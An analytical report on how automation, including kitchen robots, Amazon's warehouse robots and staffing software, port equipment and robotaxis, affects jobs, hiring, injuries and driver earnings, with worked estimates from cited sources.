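The best-known kitchen robot is Flippy, made by the Californian company Miso Robotics. Miso first built it to turn burgers, and a restaurant in Pasadena started using it in 2018. Staff soon had to take it out of service for a while because they couldn't prepare patties fast enough to keep up with it. Miso later moved the arm to the fryer, which is an easier job. Cameras and a learned model identify the food in each basket. The arm lowers the basket into the oil, lifts it out when the time is up and tips the food into a tray. People restock the frozen food, season and bag the cooked food, and clean the fryer.

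The burger chain White Castle began testing Flippy, a robot arm that fries food, in 2020 and announced in 2022 that it would put the arm in 100 more restaurants. There seems to be no reliable public count of how many are now working. Frying is well suited to automation, but the arm takes over only one station, and in quiet hours the person at that station would also have been doing other work.

The Infinite Kitchen automates assembly. A turntable moves each bowl under a series of dispensers, which drop in the ingredients the customer chose. The salad chain Sweetgreen owned the technology until Wonder, a food company run by Marc Lore, bought it for $186.4 million in December 2025. In PYMNTS's *Wonder’s Robot Cooks Circles Around Every Human on the Line* (2026), Lore says the machine makes 500 bowls an hour, compared with 30 to 45 for a worker, and makes no errors.

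A restaurant can't sell 500 bowls an hour for long, so one machine won't replace the 11 to 17 people those figures imply. Suppose a restaurant sells 600 bowls in a 12-hour day, 150 of them in the busiest hour. If each worker fills 40 bowls an hour, it needs about four people filling bowls in that hour and one or two for the rest of the day, or roughly 20 hours of work. With the machine, somebody still has to refill the dispensers, add anything they can't handle and pass the bowls to customers. If that takes one person all day, the machine saves about eight hours of work a day. At $20 an hour, that is about $58,000 a year, less than half of what the hypothetical kitchen machine had to save to pay for itself in five years.

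A busier restaurant would save more, and the machine may also increase sales by shortening the lunchtime queue. But staff still have to wash lettuce, cook chicken and clean up, and the comparison of bowls per hour doesn't include that work.

By June 2026 the Infinite Kitchen was working in more than 20 Sweetgreen restaurants. Wonder planned to try it in Manhattan that year and to install 50 to 100 in its own kitchens in 2027. Sweetgreen continues to use the machines under a supply agreement, so the sale doesn't show that it was disappointed with them. The sale illustrates the cost of developing equipment for a small chain. Spread over 20 restaurants, $186.4 million comes to more than $9 million each, so the technology is worth far more to an owner who can install it in hundreds of places or sell it to others.

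### Why food factories came before restaurant kitchens

Robot arms have made more progress in ready-meal factories. Chef Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, makes arms that portion food into trays on a moving conveyor. PYMNTS's *Robot Arms Finally Crack the Meal Assembly Line* (2026) reports the company's claim that its arms have handled more than 120 million servings. Rigid machines had made little economic sense for manufacturers with many recipes, because the ingredients differ from one recipe to the next. An arm with learned software can scoop rice in the morning and diced vegetables in the afternoon.

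Chef's customers report widely varying results. Café Spice said it doubled or tripled the output of each line and cut the excess food in its trays by 67 per cent, while Amy's Kitchen reported a 17 per cent gain in labour productivity. The Amy's Kitchen figure is the better guide to labour saved, because a line can double its output without halving the number of people on it.

A factory has several advantages over a restaurant. It may fill thousands of identical trays in a row, it can run for two or three shifts, and no customer is waiting when a robot arm stops. Chef also rents out its robots, so customers don't have to pay the full price upfront.

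The division of labour probably matters just as much. On a factory line, each worker typically adds one ingredient, so an arm that can only handle rice can do one worker's whole job. In a salad shop, one worker adds all the ingredients, so the same arm would save a few seconds per bowl, but the shop would still need the worker. A restaurant robot therefore has to handle almost the whole menu before it reduces wage costs.

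### Pizza trucks and delivery robots

Zume, a Californian start-up founded in 2015, tried to automate pizza making. Robots spread the sauce and put the pizzas into ovens, and people added the toppings. Its most ambitious idea was to finish baking the pizzas in trucks on the way to customers. According to press accounts, the cheese slid about when the trucks moved, so drivers had to park while the pizzas baked. Zume raised more than $400 million, most of it from SoftBank. It stopped making pizza in January 2020, laid off hundreds of employees and turned to packaging, then closed in 2023.

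Zume's economics may have been a worse problem than the sliding cheese. Its robots did only a small part of the work of making a cheap product, and the company still had to pay for toppings, trucks and drivers. Automation can't save much in wages at a pizza shop with two cooks. Cooking in a vehicle may still be workable. Tord Olav Dønnum of Shin Starr, which has run Korean barbecue trucks with robotic kitchens, told Slawsky (2026), in *Tord Olav Dønnum on the future of autonomous foodservice*, that its machines cook a meal in four to five minutes.

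Robots that carry meals along the pavement have become more common. Starship Technologies reported about 2,700 of them in October 2025, and Serve Robotics said in December that its fleet had passed 2,000, so these two companies together had more vehicles than Waymo. The robots replace some of a courier's work but very little of a restaurant's. Restaurant staff load them, remote operators help them at difficult crossings or when they get stuck, and customers usually have to come outside to collect the food. The pavement is not an enclosed workplace, but a small robot moving at about walking pace can stop almost anywhere without much danger, although it may block someone in a wheelchair.

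### Low wages and small sites

Restaurants have strong reasons to cut labour costs. PYMNTS cites a National Restaurant Association finding that full-service restaurants typically spend 36.5 per cent of their sales on labour. But each site employs few people, at low wages, and customers mostly come at mealtimes. An automated crane can replace several shifts of well-paid drivers, while a fryer arm replaces part of one cook's day, and the restaurant often still needs that cook for the other work.

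Many owners also lack the money to invest. PYMNTS reports that only 42 per cent of US restaurants were profitable in 2024, and Restaurant Business reports that more franchisees went bankrupt in the first months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Those who have bought AI have yet to see much return. *Restaurants Boost AI and Tech Investment Amid Margin Pressure*, from the software supplier Qu, says that only 5 per cent of restaurant brands in Qu's 2026 survey reported measurable value from AI.

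Most of these limits did not apply to ordering. A chain can spread the cost of an app over thousands of restaurants, and customers use their own phones. Adding a restaurant requires connecting the app to its till, while automating another kitchen requires buying, installing and repairing another machine. This explains the sequence better than the idea that enclosed workplaces are automated first, since the kitchen was always the more controlled setting.

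Technical difficulty has still played a part, because robots have only recently become able to handle soft food across many recipes. But it does not seem to be the only obstacle, since the makers of machines that already work are looking for sites with more customers and longer hours than ordinary kitchens have. Shin Starr is aiming at airports, and Appetronix builds autonomous kitchens for airports, hospitals and universities.

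## Jobs, hiring and injuries in warehouses, ports and restaurants

Employment has not collapsed in any of the three sectors, according to official figures. US warehouse jobs have more than doubled since Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012, and employment in port-related work and restaurants is close to its earlier levels. Employment might still have been higher without the machines, which have also changed the work of the people who remain.

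### Employment beside the spread of machines

| Sector | Employment | Machines | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouses | Amazon's US workforce more than tripled between 2018 and 2025, to almost 1.2 million | Amazon's fleet grew from about 100,000 robots to a million | Online shopping grew, and Amazon opened many buildings |
| Ports | US jobs supporting water transport rose from 99,500 in 1987 to 106,400 in 2025 | Four of the ten largest US container ports acquired driverless equipment | Trade grew, and most of these jobs are not dock work |
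| Restaurants | 12.4 million US jobs in October 2026, close to the level before the pandemic | Kiosks and apps spread to most large chains | The pandemic closed restaurants and changed how people order |

The figures for Amazon's workforce come from an October 2025 New York Times article by Karen Weise, which Postal Times reposted as *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs With Robots*.

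These comparisons can't show what the machines did to employment, because employment depends on two things at once:

employment = volume of work × labour needed per unit

If a warehouse ships twice as many parcels as before and its machines cut the labour per parcel by 40 per cent, its workforce grows by 20 per cent (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). If the extra parcels would have come anyway, the machines have reduced employment, because the warehouse would otherwise have needed twice its original staff. But if the parcels came only because the machines made delivery cheaper and faster, the machines have created jobs, even though the headcount is the same. Growing firms also buy more machines, so robots and jobs can rise together even if neither causes the other.

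Comparing individual buildings has similar problems. Amazon has fewer workers per facility than at any time in 16 years, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis cited by Fortune. But some of that drop came from opening small delivery stations, which employ few people with or without robots.

There seems to be no convincing causal study of how warehouse robots affect employment or wages. A good one might compare warehouses that got robots early with similar ones that got them later. But Amazon chooses which buildings to automate and can move orders between them. If it moves orders from an ordinary warehouse to an automated one nearby, the comparison would miss the resulting job losses at the ordinary one.

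### Amazon's plan to avoid hiring

According to the documents behind Weise's article, Amazon's automation team expected the company to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States whom it would otherwise need by 2027. *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025) reports an expected saving of about 30 cents on each item that Amazon picks, packs and delivers. The number of hires avoided would reach about 600,000 by 2033. Particle.news adds that Amazon expected its sales to double by then with no increase in its US headcount, and that the savings from 2025 to 2027 would total roughly $12.6 billion.

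The figures for savings are at least consistent with each other. At 30 cents an item, saving $12.6 billion in three years would take 42 billion items, or 14 billion a year, about as many as Amazon's engineers say its workers stow by hand. If the number of hires avoided rose evenly to 160,000 over the three years, Amazon would need 240,000 fewer years of work and would save about $52,500 for each. A year of warehouse labour could plausibly cost that much, so the saving could come almost entirely from employing fewer people.

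To meet its more ambitious target for 2033, doubling sales with the same number of people, Amazon would have to raise sales per worker by about 9 per cent a year for eight years. If staffing grew in step with sales, the company would need another 1.2 million people, so the estimate of 600,000 avoided hires seems to be based on Amazon needing only half that many even without the new machines. The number of hires avoided depends heavily on this assumption, which nobody will ever be able to check directly.

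Amazon called the leaked documents incomplete and pointed to its plan to hire 250,000 seasonal workers in 2025. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon plans record 300k holiday hires*, reports that Amazon planned to hire more than 300,000 people for the 2026 holidays, while other retailers were cutting back. This is good evidence that the warehouses still need many people, but it doesn't contradict the documents, which concern staffing over several years. If each seasonal worker stayed for two months, 300,000 of them would do as much work as 50,000 people employed all year.

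Warehouses can also keep hiring seasonal workers after automating much of their ordinary work. A robot bought for the December peak would sit idle for much of the year, whereas Amazon pays seasonal workers only for the weeks it needs them. Machines may therefore take over more of the steady work and leave people with a larger share of the temporary work. From January 2027, Amazon will offer healthcare from the first day to seasonal staff who work at least 30 hours a week, which suggests that it still has to compete for them.

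Amazon's chief roboticist, Tye Brady, has defended the robots on different grounds. According to Nusca, Brady said at a 2025 conference that they would replace tasks, leaving long-serving workers with higher-level work. But Brady also said the aim was to eliminate "every menial, mundane, and repetitive job out there". The difference between a task and a job matters less when a job consists mainly of one task. If a machine takes over the picking from someone who spends the whole shift doing it, Amazon has to find that person other work or stop employing them.

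Amazon's published headcount won't soon show whether the plan is working. The company had about 1,576,000 employees worldwide at the end of 2025, according to its annual report to investors, *Form 10-K* (2026). That total combines office and warehouse staff and leaves out contractors and temporary staff. If it stayed level while sales rose, the plan might be working, or Amazon might have shifted work to contractors.

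### Who loses when a company stops hiring

A worwho is dismissed loses their pay and perhaps years of seniority. If a company avoids a hire instead, the loss falls on someone who would have taken the job, such as a school leaver or someone laid off by another employer. They may never know that the job could have existed, so they can't claim severance pay or ask a union to represent them. The harm to each person is probably smaller on average than from a dismissal, since some would have found equally good work elsewhere, but it could be serious in a town with few other large employers.

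Amazon estimated in an internal analysis, described by Notebookcheck, that its warehouse in Stone Mountain, Georgia, would need up to 1,200 fewer workers after conversion to the robotic layout used at Shreveport, Louisiana. It planned to achieve most of the reduction by not replacing ordinary warehouse workers who left.

That could happen quickly, because so many people leave. A New York Times investigation in 2021 found that turnover among Amazon's hourly workers was about 150 per cent a year, according to Business Insider's *Amazon says it knows it could run out of available workers* (2022). At that rate, a warehouse with 3,000 workers has to hire about 4,500 people a year to stay the same size. If it stopped hiring and people continued to leave at random, it would lose 1,200 workers in about four months. In practice the decline would slow, because new recruits tend to leave soonest and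 the warehouse would no longer be taking any on. The turnover rate may have fallen since 2021, though Quartz's *Amazon now has 1 million robots* cites an advocacy group's finding that it was still twice the industry average.

The jobs that automation eliminates are even harder to see when a warehouse is new, because nobody is laid off. Amazon opened a warehouse based on the Shreveport design in Virginia Beach in April 2025. When the company announced the project in 2023, Virginia's governor said it would bring about 1,000 full-time jobs, according to Gizmodo. Shreveport employs roughly a quarter fewer people than it would without automation. If the same is true in Virginia Beach, a conventional building would have created about 1,330 jobs, or 330 more.

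Robots also create technical work. Amazon told Quartz that Shreveport needs 30 per cent more people in reliability, maintenance and engineering. It could still need a quarter fewer people overall. For example, if a conventional warehouse had 2,000 workers, 100 of them in technical jobs, the automated version would have 1,500, with 130 in technical jobs. The site would gain 30 technical jobs and lose 530 others. Some warehouse workers could train for the new jobs, and more than 300,000 Amazon employees have used its education scheme, but there would be far fewer openings than people who might want them.

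Some of the avoided hires may never have happened anyway. According to Mellor (2022), in *Amazon's warehouse problems*, an internal Amazon memo warned in 2021 that the company could run out of people to hire for its US warehouses by 2024. If Amazon could not have found 600,000 more workers at the wages it was willing to pay, robots did not take all of those jobs from people. But the memo's forecast was based on Amazon continuing business as usual. Amazon could also have raised pay or made the work easier to stay in, so even where nobody loses a job, robots may deprive workers of the better terms that a shortage would have brought.

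Amazon's recent mass layoffs have mostly affected office workers. In October 2025 the company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs, roughly 4 per cent of its corporate workforce, according to Fortune. Office workers stay in their jobs longer than warehouse staff, so reducing their numbers through attrition would have taken longer.

### Software that decides where people work

Amazon is also automating some of its warehouse managers' decisions. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) summarises a June 2026 Business Insider report on a tool called Full Facility Load Balancing. About every three minutes, the software compares the number of people at each station with the flow of packages and identifies workers who could move from an overstaffed station to a busier one. The first tests covered loading packages into outbound carts.

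Amazon's internal documents projected that the tool would save nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year, or roughly $28 an hour. Those hours equal about 3,400 full-time jobs, far fewer than the 160,000 hires that Amazon hoped to avoid with robots. Amazon said the figures were inaccurate and came from hypothetical models. It aimed to have the tool in all its North American fulfilment centres that use robots by the end of 2026.

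In July 2026 Business Insider followed up with a report on internal messages in which managers ignored the software's recommendations or asked engineers to switch the controls off. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* describes complaints from some managers that the software took people away from urgent work, and from one that it did not account for individual workers' strengths. The complaints don't prove that the software was wrong, because managers have a reason to keep spare staff if their own area will fall behind without them. But a manager may well know that someone is slow at a station because of a sore shoulder, which the package counts don't show.

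Amazon planned internally to give managers less discretion. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the follow-up, one planning document described good recommendations to managers as necessary but not enough, and set enforcement as the goal for 2026. Amazon replied that it was testing the technology at only a few US sites, that managers still made the final decisions and that the complaints were not widespread. The episode illustrates the organisational resistance that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect to slow the effects of AI. The software could apparently produce a staffing plan, but Amazon could not get its managers to follow it.

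A related test covers workers in support roles, whose hours are harder to link to a specific package. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) tests system for warehouse staff to track check-ins* describes wearable devices that record when these workers check in at a station. These roles account for about 85 million labour hours, equivalent to some 41,000 full-time workers. One aim of the test is to reduce the hours Amazon considers unproductive.

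Nobody has published evidence on how either system affects workers' health. If the hours saved are short waits between tasks, workers lose pauses when they might have rested. But moving between stations could make the work less repetitive. Which effect matters more would depend on how often Amazon moves people and whether it gives them time to recover, and it hasn't released data on either.

### Injuries in warehouses with robots

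The best study of warehouse robots and injuries, by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, covers annual records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020. Robotic warehouses had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and 77 per cent more non-severe injuries than traditional ones. *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*, from Greenwood's university, George Mason, defines severe injuries as those that make workers miss days of work, such as broken bones. Non-severe injuries, often strains or repetitive motion injuries, may put workers on lighter duties but don't keep them at home.

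Both results fit what the robots do. They carry the shelves, so people do less of the heavy lifting and long-distance walking that can cause serious accidents. Workers instead stand at a station and repeat the same few movements as each shelf arrives. The three researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites often described the work as less exhausting, but some had to pick two to three times as many items an hour as workers elsewhere, and some wrote of burnout or "zoning out".

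To test whether the pace was responsible, the researchers looked at busy periods such as Prime Day and Black Friday. They compared sprains and strains, which repetitive work can cause, with injuries such as cuts and fractures. Their method takes three differences:

extra strain injuries = (rise in strains − rise in other injuries at robotic sites) − (rise in strains − rise in other injuries at traditional sites)

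Suppose that in a busy period strains rise by 30 and other injuries by 10 at robotic sites, while strains rise by 12 and other injuries by 8 at traditional ones. Strains then rise by 20 more than other injuries at robotic sites and by 4 more at traditional ones, so robotic sites have 16 extra strain injuries. Anything that raises all injuries equally, such as a rush of inexperienced staff, cancels out. The researchers did find a relative increase in sprains and strains at robotic sites, which supports the explanation that faster, more repetitive work causes some of the harm.

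The study still can't prove that robots caused the whole difference, because Amazon chose which buildings got them, and those buildings may differ in age or in the goods they handle. Whether an injury counts as severe also depends partly on what managers do afterward. If managers at a robotic site can more easily give light duties to a worker with a bad wrist, the injury counts as non-severe there but might have counted as severe in a traditional warehouse. Part of the fall in severe injuries and the rise in non-severe ones could therefore come from how sites manage injured workers. This would not explain why strains rise so much at busy times.

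The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of US labour unions, has reported higher rates of serious injury at Amazon's robotic sites than at its other warehouses. The coalition counts an injury as serious if the worker either misses work or goes on light duty, a definition that includes many of the injuries Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran call non-severe. Its finding therefore does not necessarily contradict the 40 per cent reduction.

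The same records can support both findings, as this example shows. It uses invented starting rates and assumes that every non-severe injury leads to light duty.

| Injuries per 100 workers a year | Traditional site | Robotic site | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker misses days of work | 4.0 | 2.4 | −40% |
| Worker goes on light duty | 4.0 | 7.1 | +77% |
| Both together | 8.0 | 9.5 | +19% |

The combined injury rate rises if the traditional site has more than about 52 light-duty injuries for every 100 that cause missed work, and falls if it has fewer.

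The coalition compared average rates between groups of buildings, so its result also reflects any other differences between them. A statistical model can adjust for such differences only if researchers can measure them or they stay fixed over time. The coalition's member unions also have an interest in criticising Amazon, just as Amazon has an interest in presenting its robots as a safety measure. The academic study is better evidence on what robots change, but the coalition's broader count is useful because an injury can be serious even if the worker turns up the next day.

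Injury rates can also fall per item while rising per worker. If each worker at the robotic site in the example handled twice as many items, injuries per item would fall by about 41 per cent, even though each worker would be 19 per cent more likely to get hurt. A company could truthfully report fewer injuries per million parcels while the job became more dangerous.

Busy periods are dangerous in any case. The US Senate's HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, published internal Amazon data showing more than 10 recordable injuries per 100 workers during Prime Day in 2019. Recordable injuries are those a company must disclose to the federal workplace safety agency. The rate was more than double the industry average, although comparing Amazon's busiest days with other firms' ordinary ones makes the gap look larger.

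### Two claims about dock jobs

The main dispute about ports concerns California. A study commissioned by the dockworkers' union estimated that automation at two terminals, in Los Angeles and Long Beach, had eliminated roughly 600 of some 13,000 jobs, or nearly 5 per cent. The employers' association, PMA, replies that the West Coast dock workforce has grown by 50 per cent since 2002. Each side paid for its own figure. Both could be right, because the workforce can grow across the whole coast even if automation eliminates jobs at two terminals.

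The union's figure is an estimate of how many more jobs there would have been if the two terminals had kept conventional equipment. The loss must be measured against a much larger workforce than theirs, since PMA's whole coast has only about 16,000 registered dockworkers, plus part-timers. The share of jobs lost at the two terminals would therefore be far higher than 5 per cent. The estimate also depends on how much cargo they would have handled without automation. If the rebuilding attracted ships that would otherwise have gone to another coast, some of the jobs counted as lost would never have existed in California. If the ships came from the terminal next door, that terminal may have lost work too.

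PMA's figure covers job growth along the whole coast, whatever the cause. If it refers to registered dockworkers, the workforce rose from about 10,600 to nearly 16,000, an increase of some 5,300. A loss of 600 jobs would be easy to miss in a rise of that size. Employers also did not win the right to automate whole terminals until 2008, so the first six years of growth are not evidence of how driverless terminals affect jobs. PMA's figure is good evidence that automation has not destroyed dock work on the West Coast, but it doesn't contradict the union's estimate.

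A better test would compare hours worked per container at the two terminals before and after they automated, and also look at how hours and cargo changed at neighbouring terminals. Headcount alone can mislead, even at a single terminal, because a rebuilt terminal may handle far more cargo.

The West Coast contract guarantees eligible registered dockworkers a weekly income, so they would lose less pay than most workers if a machine removed a shift. Part-timers don't have the same protection. They take the shifts that registered members leave, often hoping to become registered, so they would probably lose work first. As in Amazon's warehouses, much of the loss may fall on people who were waiting for a permanent job.

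On the East Coast, the contract's staffing rule for new yard cranes makes it harder to cut jobs. Automation has not prevented large pay rises for dockworkers with a strong union, but the workers won those rises by striking, not because of the machines.

Evidence on injuries is much weaker for ports than for warehouses. In a 2017 McKinsey survey, people in the industry said automated ports were safer, which makes sense because workers can't be run over in a yard they don't enter. But the survey only collected opinions, and there seems to be no port study comparable to the one of Amazon's 141 warehouses. Lashing, among the more dangerous jobs on the quay, is also one of the least automated.

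### What happens to restaurant staff

Restaurants employ more people than warehouses or ports, but there is the least evidence about how automation has affected their jobs. No large chain seems to have published staffing hours for its restaurants before and after it installed kiosks. National employment figures can't show the effect either. If each of the 13,600 McDonald's restaurants in the United States cut the 50 hours of labour a week that voice ordering might save, the chain would lose the equivalent of 17,000 full-time jobs. That would be a large change for McDonald's but only about 0.14 per cent of US restaurant employment, which can easily change by more than that for unrelated reasons.

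McDonald's says it does not intend to reduce staffing, which is plausible because an owner can use the hours saved for other work, such as preparing food faster or bringing orders to cars. Kiosks also don't do any of the cooking, so the kitchen may need more people if customers order more. These are good reasons to doubt that each kiosk replaces a cashier. But franchisees own most of the restaurants and decide how many people to schedule, so staffing may not match the company's intentions.

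Restaurant chains could also reduce employment without dismissing anyone, because their workers change jobs often. But Taco Bell claims that staff quit less often where software takes orders. If that is right, the software makes the job better for people who have one and reduces the number of openings for everyone else. Hiring at those restaurants could then fall without any fall in the number of jobs.

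Lordan and Neumark's study of minimum wages can't show whether a restaurant that installs a machine later employs fewer people or pays them differently.

Taco Bell is well placed to measure how voice ordering affects hours, pay and turnover, because it has introduced the software gradually. It could compare changes at restaurants that had the software with changes at similar restaurants that were still waiting for it. The chain and its franchisees presumably have the payroll records. They may not want to publish them, since staff would be alarmed if the software saved a lot of labour, and investors would be disappointed if it didn't.

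Kitchen machines are harder to study because so few are in use. A fryer arm should prevent some burns by keeping people away from hot oil, but it could also create new risks for whoever cleans or unjams it. Suppose 100 restaurants have a total of ten fryer burns a year, and installing fryer arms prevents three of them. A drop that small could easily happen by chance. Researchers would need many more installations, or many more years, to know whether the machines made kitchen work safer.

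## How far robotaxis have spread, and what has happened to drivers

By late 2026 robotaxis were making roughly one in seven ride-hailing trips in San Francisco, but only about one in a hundred across the United States. Ride-hailing drivers in four robotaxi cities earned less per hour in mid-2025 than a year earlier, but the 2026 figures are more mixed. There seems to be no study that separates the effect of robotaxis on drivers' pay from other causes.

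### Waymo's cities, cars and rides

Waymo began 2026 with service in five cities. In September it started admitting riders who had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing the total to 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). On 14 October it opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. Denver gets far more snow than the other cities, so the first winter of service there will test the cars in weather they have mostly avoided.

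The fleet grew from about 1,500 cars in May 2025 to 2,500 that November, according to S&P Global (2025). It had at least 3,800 by September 2026, according to Bloomberg figures that Herger reproduced in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026).

| Area | Cars | Service area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 330 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 120 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | 350 |
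| Austin | over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 100 |
| Miami | over 200 | 100 |
| Eight others | from a few dozen to just over 100 each | about 50 to 60 each |

More than half of the cars are in California, where the state regulator publishes ride counts. Hubbard (2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides for September, or about 357,000 a week, in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That was 50 per cent more than a year earlier, but only 8 per cent above the previous weekly peak in April. Rides had dropped to around 288,000 a week in July and August, which Hubbard suspects was due to the pause in freeway service.

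Herger's estimate of 4 million rides a month nationally looks too high. It assumes 1.4 million a month in the San Francisco Bay Area, but the regulator counted an average of 1.36 million a month for all of California in the third quarter. If Waymo's cars elsewhere were as busy as its roughly 2,150 in California, the national total in September would have been about 630,000 rides a week. Cars in newer cities are probably less busy, so the true figure is likely between 630,000 and the 500,000 a week that Waymo has reported. Quartz gives Waymo's target as one million.

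Robotaxis still stop running in conditions that human drivers work through. On 22 November, San Francisco's mayor said Waymo had agreed to pause service the next day, ahead of heavy rain and very high tides (St. Clair, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, 2026).

### Tesla, Zoox, China and trucks

In one week of October 2026, Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's, and Elon Musk declared the contest over. Nationally, Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla, as Lambert pointed out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026). Amazon's Zoox is much smaller. According to The Rideshare Guy, a site for ride-hailing drivers, it was giving free rides in parts of San Francisco with about 50 vehicles and planned to start charging for them in late 2026.

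The biggest robotaxi services outside the United States are in China. Baidu reported that its Apollo Go service was providing more than 250,000 driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, about as many as S&P Global reported for Waymo that autumn.

Driverless trucks are well behind robotaxis. Aurora began regular driverless freight runs only in 2025. Of the about two million heavy-truck drivers in the United States, long-distance drivers are the most exposed, because motorway driving makes up most of their job and is what many developers want to automate. So far, there are too few driverless trucks to have displaced a measurable number of drivers.

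### Robotaxis' share of ride-hailing

In June 2026 Waymo took 15 per cent of the money people spent on ride-hailing in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and 16 per cent in Phoenix. These are estimates by the research firm YipitData, which Darth Sahara relayed in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (2026), a Russian summary of a Business Insider article. Waymo's share of trips is a little lower, because its rides cost more. The price-comparison app Obi found that Waymo charged 12.7 per cent more than Uber in San Francisco, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. If all of its competitors charged what Uber did, then:

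share of trips = (15 ÷ 1.127) ÷ (15 ÷ 1.127 + 85) ≈ 13.5 per cent

A year earlier, YipitData had put Waymo's share of the San Francisco market at 27 per cent, ahead of Lyft, as The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) reported. The share has almost certainly not halved, since Waymo's rides in California rose by half over the year to September. The two figures can't be compared, because Waymo has expanded its service area and so changed the territory over which analysts calculate its share. A company can have a large share of a few central districts and a much smaller share of a whole metropolitan area.

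The national share needs a rougher sum. Lyft reported about 828 million rides in 2024. If that was a quarter of the market, Americans took some 3.3 billion ride-hailing trips that year, or 64 million a week. With Waymo at 600,000 a week:

600,000 ÷ 64,000,000 ≈ 0.9 per cent

Tesla would add a little to this. The assumption about Lyft could be well off, but even if the market were half or twice the estimated size, Waymo's share would still be between 0.5 and 2 per cent.

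S&P Global expects driverless cars to make about 10 per cent of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, according to Quartz. To get there from 1 per cent, their share would have to grow by nearly 80 per cent a year for four years. At California's growth rate of 50 per cent a year, it would reach only 5 per cent, so the forecast depends on robotaxi use growing faster in new cities than it is now in California.

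Even in Los Angeles County, only a small minority of residents used robotaxi services like Waymo in early 2026, according to a survey of 1,280 residents by USC Schaeffer, a research centre at the University of Southern California. Those who did tended to be younger and better educated.

### The people who look after the cars

An Uber driver also cleans the car, refuels it, takes it to the garage and notices when a passenger has left a phone behind. GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) quotes Leah Kaplan, who worked on a study of robotaxi labour at George Washington University, as saying it was easy to forget "all the other pieces that the driver was providing". A robotaxi company has to pay people to do this work. GW Engineering's *Rethinking the Road* (2024) describes the university researchers' model of robotaxi running costs, which includes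 these wages because a comparison that only removes the driver's pay makes robotaxis look too cheap.

Some people who used to drive for Lyft now clean and service Waymos, according to Landymore (2026) in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, told Burleigh (2026) of Fortune that the company would still need technicians and operators.

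Waymo will probably need far fewer depot workers than the number of drivers its cars could replace. In September, its cars in California each gave about 24 rides a day. If a fleet of 1,200 cars did the same, and each car needed an hour a day of cleaning, charging and inspection, the depot work would take 150 eight-hour shifts a day. Human drivers giving two rides an hour would need 1,800 eight-hour shifts to provide the same 28,800 rides. Remote staff, mechanics and people who recover stranded cars would narrow the gap, but they would have to outnumber the depot workers eleven to one to close it.

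The depot jobs may be better in some ways, since employees earn a fixed wage and don't pay for the car. But the shifts and location are set, which won't suit someone who drives for a few hours between other commitments.

### Whether a car that asks for help is driverless

The dispute over remote assistance became prominent with Cruise, a General Motors company that later closed. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise had about 1.5 support workers per car, and that they stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied that the cars received remote help 2 to 4 per cent of the time. Cruise told CNBC that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. The two staffing ratios are compatible because the first counts all operations staff, while the second counts only the people who answer the cars' requests.

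Waymo's cars seem to need much less help than Cruise's did. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops at which remote staff assisted a car in California in the third quarter of 2026. That is one for every 206 miles, or less than one a day per car. The comparison is rough because the count may leave out questions that staff answer while a car is moving.

The same figure, which comes to about 73 stops an hour across the state, gives a rough idea of how many people the work needs. If each stop took two minutes, two or three people could handle the average load, and if each took ten minutes, about twelve could. Waymo must need more than that, because requests bunch together, as they did during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. Stops per mile also did not fall between the second and third quarters, so at that rate a fleet that drives twice as far will need twice as much help.

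Brooks doesn't count cars that get help from remote staff as fully driverless, as his scoring of his own forecasts showed. Defenders can reply that these cars still meet SAE's definition of Level 4, because Waymo's remote staff only advise the car while its own software steers and brakes.

Waymo's service can't run for long without people, and a company that advertises cars that drive themselves ought to say so. But the number of cars per helper matters most for employment, and if one person can help dozens of cars, the cars replace nearly all of the driving labour rather than shifting it to remote workers.

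### Fares, vehicle costs and empty miles

Removing the driver has not yet made rides cheap. In Obi's San Francisco comparison, Waymo's average fare was 12.7 per cent higher than Uber's. Waymo's fare had fallen 3.6 per cent since April 2025 while Uber's had risen 12 per cent, which implies that the gap had been about 31 per cent. Waymo's cars also took longer to arrive, at 5.7 minutes against 3.2 for Uber. Tesla charged only $8.17 a ride on average, but passengers waited more than 15 minutes, and Tesla was paying employees to drive, so its price is a poor guide to the cost of a driverless ride.

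At California's rate of 24 rides a day per car, the price of a robotaxi matters less than it once did. If a car costs $100,000 and lasts five years, it would give nearly 44,000 rides, at about $2.30 each for the car. A $150,000 car would cost about $3.40 a ride.

Empty driving is a bigger problem. In the third quarter, 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 per cent in the second. The average ride was 4.25 miles, and cars drove another 3.9 miles empty per ride. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that they may have been poorly distributed after the freeway pause.

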